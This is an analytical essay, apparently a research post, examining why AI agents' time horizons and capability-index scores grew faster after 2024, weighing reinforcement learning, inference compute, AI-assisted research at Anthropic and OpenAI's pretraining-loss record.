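The available cost evidence also suggests that horizons have some room to grow through more inference. David Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that METR had recently limited agents to about 8 million tokens per run. On the longer tasks, this cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person, even though agents reasoned a lot before each action and often proposed and reviewed several actions. Reusing earlier computation (caching) lowers the cost further. If the AIME figures carry over, a tenfold increase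 in inference could multiply horizons by about five without making agents cost more than people. But Rein was describing agents with horizons of about two hours, and he expected cost to become a more serious issue on very long tasks.

A better test of Ord's explanation is to compare models run at the same reasoning setting, which Epoch AI's table lists for METR's runs. o1, o3 and GPT-5 all ran at "medium", and the horizon rose from 39 to 137 minutes in less than eight months, a doubling time of 4.2 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both ran with a reasoning budget labelled 16K, and the horizon rose from 56 to 289 minutes, a doubling time of 3.8 months.

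Growth therefore stayed fast without higher reasoning settings. Inference compute may still have risen, because a newer model may use more tokens at "medium" than an older one, and a limit on reasoning at each step doesn't limit the number of steps. METR also checks whether each model had enough tokens, and agents that can use a large token budget well benefit more from having one. Still, inference compute better explains the jump that came with the first reasoning models than the growth from one reasoning model to the next.

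### The 2024 bend in Epoch AI's index

The best ECI score, like METR's time horizon, has started to grow faster. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date, using 17 record-setting models from late 2021 to 2025, and the best fit bends in April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1). When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line scored better than a straight one about 80 or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra parameters. It did not test a smooth curve against the bent line.

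The date looks slightly too early for reinforcement learning to be the cause, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The fitting method may explain this. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model, and found that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. The reasoning line started 4.7 points above the other in September 2024, so lines with those slopes would meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A fit that forces its two lines to connect has to place the bend before the jump, even if progress only sped up with the first reasoning models.

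Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, which exceeds what inputs explain by much less than a 3.6-month doubling time does. The analysis predates the 2026 models, so we can't use it to determine which doubling time is right for the whole period.

ECI combines many benchmarks and also grew faster, so METR's task suite alone is unlikely to have produced the faster growth. Errors in METR's human completion times and the small number of METR tasks between one and four hours don't affect ECI. But as Lewis pointed out, many of ECI's benchmarks test mathematics and coding, which reinforcement learning improves most. Epoch AI also often uses scores from models at high reasoning settings, so inference compute remains a possible cause.

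Checking METR's time horizon against ECI would not reveal whether benchmarks in general overstate progress, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal data suggests they do. If developers train for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, ECI and METR's horizon will both grow faster while progress on other work lags behind.

The index can also help distinguish whether the horizon grew faster because elasticity rose or because effective compute grew faster. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier's gain of 0.69 points a year after April 2024 corresponds to effective compute growing about 60-fold a year, or 1.78 orders of magnitude. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplied it by 3.7, the same factor this calculation gave for the years before the break.

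On this measure, the elasticity didn't change and effective compute grew twice as fast. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because benchmark scores closely track the time horizon. It also pairs capability data that end in 2025 with a horizon trend that runs to late 2026. But it provides a consistent account of the period, in which reinforcement learning raised efficiency on the kinds of task that benchmarks measure, and the horizon rose by about the usual multiple per tenfold increase in effective compute.

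The industry-wide bend also combines companies whose growth sped up at different times. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models. Time horizon growth for Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both bends.

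Epoch AI's scores support the timing. Anthropic's best model gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and about 21 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The proposed cause is less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained ten AECI points over its June 2024 predecessor with no improvement in loss, so training after pretraining was helping Anthropic well before its bend. Loss was also lower by 2026, so better pretraining contributed to the later speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a rival explanation from METR, which attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research.

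### The return to seven months that forecasters expected

If reinforcement learning gave the horizon a one-time boost, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute. Some forecasters predicted this in early 2026, expecting growth to slow during the year and return to a seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Even then, two years of 3.5-month doublings would have left horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

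If the doubling time had immediately returned to seven months, the longest time horizon would have reached only 16 hours by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours, so an immediate return is unlikely. If the doubling time had lengthened steadily over the year from 3.5 months to seven, the longest horizon would have reached about 30 hours, and if it had stayed at 3.6 months, about 50 hours. The measured 40 hours falls between these two estimates and is too imprecise to tell which is closer.

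ECI gives a clearer answer for the first half of the year. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning frontier advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. A slowdown that began in January should have started to bend that line. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5 still had the best score, about 2.5 points below the extended line. That gap is little evidence of a slowdown, because it equals only about two months of progress, is within the 90% prediction range, and was measured just before the autumn's new models came out.

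Anthropic's figures for the autumn show no slowdown either. Its best internal model scored 175.8 on AECI in August and 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points in three months. The same gain had taken eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A point may not represent the same improvement at both ends of the scale, since AECI scores Claude Fable 5 more than seven points higher than Epoch AI's index does. Loss also fell over those three months, from 0.238 to 0.225, so reinforcement learning was not the only thing improving.

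The forecasters' reasoning could still prove right later. They expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and reinforcement learning compute can't grow faster than total training compute forever. But they assumed nothing else would speed up in the meantime, and pretraining sped up at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

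## Whether AI-assisted research explains the faster growth

AI companies now use agents to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which is much of the work of finding better training methods. If agents speed this work up, algorithmic efficiency rises faster, so effective compute grows faster for the same growth in compute spending. The time horizon then grows faster even if the elasticity stays the same. An estimate that still assumes the old rate of efficiency growth would overstate the elasticity.

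In the research model that Whitfill and colleagues borrow from economics, agents add to labour, *L*. The growth rate of efficiency is proportional to

$$\frac{\left(E^{1-\alpha} L^{\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where *E* is experimental compute, *A* algorithmic efficiency and *α* the weight on labour, while *λ* and *β* again stand for the returns to more research and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If *α* is one half and *λ* is 1, four times as much labour doubles the growth rate of efficiency. Horizon growth rises by less than that, because part of it comes from training compute, which grows no faster than before.

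### The labour needed to double the pace

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply the whole increase. For example, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year (0.65 orders of magnitude) and efficiency grows sixfold (0.78), the total is 1.43 orders of magnitude a year. Doubling the total to 2.86 requires efficiency to grow by 2.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.8 times its old rate. Cotra gives a range of roughly 2.5 to 3 for this multiple, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

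Because the multiple applies to growth on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would have to improve about 160-fold a year instead of sixfold.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. The pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Even that is enough only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it may need to be about tenfold by now, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Having ten times the staff would achieve less, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. How fast the uplift must grow depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Ho and Whitfill's *λ*/*β* of 0.95, and the threefold yearly efficiency growth behind it, labour has to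 grow about tenfold each year, on top of normal hiring, to keep efficiency growth at twice its old rate. A fourfold uplift would have to become tenfold after five months and 40-fold after a year. If AI's contribution grew more slowly, progress would start to fall back towards its old pace.

The result also depends on the equal weights. Ho and Whitfill give experimental compute about two-thirds of the weight, which makes the labour needed roughly the cube of the multiple instead of the square. The table shows the initial uplift for three sizes of AI-driven speed-up, using the same growth rates for compute and efficiency as above. The two lower rows use 80% of the increases that METR measured in its study of Anthropic, described below.

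| Overall pace due to AI | Efficiency growth needed, relative to before | Labour, if it has half the weight | Labour, if it has a third of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.8× | 8× | 23× |
| 1.7× (Anthropic's models) | 2.3× | 5× | 13× |
| 1.3× (all developers' models) | 1.6× | 2.5× | 4× |

Direct evidence on labour covers most of this range. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold from internal models, according to Cotra. In a July post on AI research capabilities, METR (2026) cites self-reports of about fourfold from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and about twofold from METR's own work, and urges great caution about both. In the same month, Thomas Kwa (2026) used code output instead of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculated that this implies an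 uplift above twofold in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with the modelling, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

An uplift of two to four was therefore plausible by mid-2026. That would be enough to explain the smallest speed-up in the table, but not a doubling. The 12-fold figure would be enough to explain a doubling if labour has half the weight, but it is the kind of self-report that METR warns about.

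Compute could also limit what extra labour achieves. Davidson argues that if experiments were a strict bottleneck, speeding up labour alone would have made little difference, so a doubling caused by extra labour rules out the most pessimistic views, though not a bottleneck at a higher level of labour. The argument assumes that AI caused the doubling. Davidson notes that anyone who doubts this should conclude that a given amount of research effort now produces more progress than it used to.

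### Too late for 2024

AI assistance can hardly explain why progress sped up in 2024. When ECI growth accelerated that spring, the best agents had time horizons of less than ten minutes. matheus popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, estimates that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers. He doubts that the tools sped up anyone's work at an AI company before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, both released in September 2025.

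Better tools also take time to affect released models, because researchers have to learn to use the tools, find an improvement, and train a model with it. dprkay (2026) guesses in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform* that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to show up than improvements to later training. Tools from the autumn of 2025 should therefore have affected models mainly from the first half of 2026.

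AI-assisted research arrived too late to have started the fast trend, because the time horizon had already been doubling about every four months for more than a year by then. But it may have kept growth from slowing as the early gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

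Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI, Anthropic's capability index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

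With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The 1.4 figure is more relevant to the time horizon, because horizon records come from several companies. On Ho and colleagues' scale, effective compute grew by about 1.78 orders of magnitude a year after April 2024, close to the start of METR's comparison period. At that rate and an elasticity of 0.454, the horizon would double every 4.5 months. It would double every 3.2 months if progress became 1.4 times as fast, and every 2.4 months if it became 1.9 times as fast. The measured doubling time of 3.6 to 4 months is between the first two. A doubling time of 2.4 months would have raised a five-hour horizon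 to about 170 hours within a year, more than four times what METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. METR's estimate of a single horizon can easily be off by a factor of two, but a fourfold error is less likely. The frontier as a whole is therefore probably not moving twice as fast, even if Anthropic is.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including algorithmic progress estimates and details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can check the AECI trend but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the faster growth to AI. METR discloses the redactions, and its staff saw internal measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning that would help to separate the causes. Its 80% figure therefore deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, though METR considers it substantially uncertain.

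Anthropic described the speed-up from AI more cautiously in public than in private. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said research was significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

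The public AECI scores alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which was a large improvement on the models before it, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out, because they continue the steeper trend and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay refitted the graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the slope rose 1.6- to 1.7-fold, depending on when the change began, so a jump would explain only some of the apparent acceleration.

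dprkay also lists causes that have nothing to do with AI doing research. The number of researchers may be growing 1.5 to 2 times a year, and two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher's favoured explanation appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

### One speed-up at each company

nostalgebraist doubts that Anthropic's acceleration needs a new explanation at all, because reinforcement learning could have doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The frontier looks as if it has been accelerating for longer because OpenAI led after its own speed-up and Anthropic caught up after its own. Had the whole frontier doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and ECI shows nothing like that.

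Progress at other companies can help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use strong agents for research. If agents doubled Anthropic's pace, these companies should have sped up at around the same time, unless Anthropic's agents are much better or its staff use them much more. OpenAI's capability scores show no second bend in 2026, and Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

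This is a good reason to doubt that AI assistance has doubled the pace everywhere, but reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain Anthropic's record either. Reinforcement learning hardly changes pretraining loss, yet the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models kept falling during 2026. METR also had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the faster growth to AI assistance.

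Most likely, reinforcement learning and other human work started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and AI has done more to sustain it since. METR similarly allows for non-AI causes at the start and attributes only the current acceleration mostly to AI. AI's current contribution would be easier to judge if a company's progress had stayed fast for a year or two after it stopped shifting compute into reinforcement learning.

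### OpenAI's loss since 2022

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss is given as log-perplexity, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. At 0.91, the model typically gave the text that came next a probability of 40%, and at 0.76, 47%.

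Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the log-perplexity of the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't have caused this acceleration. Either OpenAI put much more compute into pretraining or its pretraining methods improved, and either way effective compute grew faster.

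Converting the change into effective compute requires the floor below which loss can't fall and the exponent that relates loss above that floor to compute. OpenAI has not published a floor for this dataset, so the table uses three assumed values. It also uses Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154 and a starting log-perplexity of 0.90.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute growth per year before 2026 | Effective compute growth per year since early 2026 | Orders of magnitude per year since early 2026 |
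|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2× | 3.4× | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 1.3× | 11× | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | 1.6× | 120× | 2.07 |

The new rate could be well below or well above the earlier central estimates, so the loss record can't give an efficiency figure for 2026. It does show that pretraining contributed little before then. In all three rows, effective compute measured by loss grew less than twofold a year, which is slower than even the lowest published trend for training compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they came out almost three years apart.

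Some of that flat stretch could be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With longer pieces, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per piece can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, progress after GPT-4 would look slower than it was. Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the dataset is small. However, a tokenizer change in 2024 wouldn't explain the fall in 2026.

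### Delayed improvements arriving together

The timing makes AI-assisted research a doubtful cause of the break in February 2026. A model released that month probably began training in late 2025, using methods that researchers had worked out earlier, when agents could do tasks of only a few hours. Pachocki suggests that many new pretraining methods could arrive as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes AI as contributing to those discoveries. These forecasts are not evidence that AI produced the gains of 2026.

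A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points to a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the model known internally as Spud brought together two years of research. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research in one model and then use compute it couldn't use before. Outsiders usually estimate that a large run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for another.

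Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 in the autumn of 2026. That is an average of 0.04 a year. If the underlying research had moved at that pace throughout, progress would look too slow in the first years and too fast in 2026, even though the speed of research had not changed.

Anthropic's record provides some support for this. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason METR gives is that Anthropic's loss had kept declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company without a backlog would be expected to show a smaller change in trend. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the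 shapes of their trends are comparable.

The backlog probably explains most of OpenAI's break at the start, but it becomes a weaker explanation the longer the fast decline lasts, because a backlog runs out. If log-perplexity keeps falling by around 0.15 a year through 2027 without a matching rise in pretraining compute, AI assistance would be a much more likely cause.

### Why capability scores did not bend as well

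If better pretraining makes agents more capable, a sevenfold faster fall in loss should also have shown up in capability scores, but neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) has a trend break in early 2026.

In a research note of 5 December 2026, described by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed as an explanation that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they produce while reasoning and acting. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between pretraining and this skill, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so the scores reflect pretraining as well as this skill. METR calls this only a possible explanation and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

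In a rough calculation with an assumed floor of 0.4 and an elasticity of 0.454, pretraining would have added about 0.06 orders of magnitude a year to the time horizon before 2026 and 0.48 a year since. The horizon grew by about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year in both periods, so the contribution from everything else, including better use of output tokens, would have had to halve from 0.84 to 0.42 just as pretraining improved.

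That would be a big coincidence, but it isn't far-fetched. If reinforcement learning accounted for all the excess growth since 2024, its contribution could have fallen by more than half around February 2026, once it used as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI would also have had more reason to fix its pretraining as the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

The straight line in ECI could also come from how people build benchmarks. dprkay notes that test developers respond to what current models can do, and model developers respond to the tests. These responses could smooth out a real change of pace. The time horizon is less affected because human completion times fix its scale, but METR also had to replace its tasks as models became too capable for them.

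Testing models with the same tight limit on output tokens would help decide between these explanations. If METR's hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should have risen slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and much faster in 2026, while scores without the limit rose steadily throughout.
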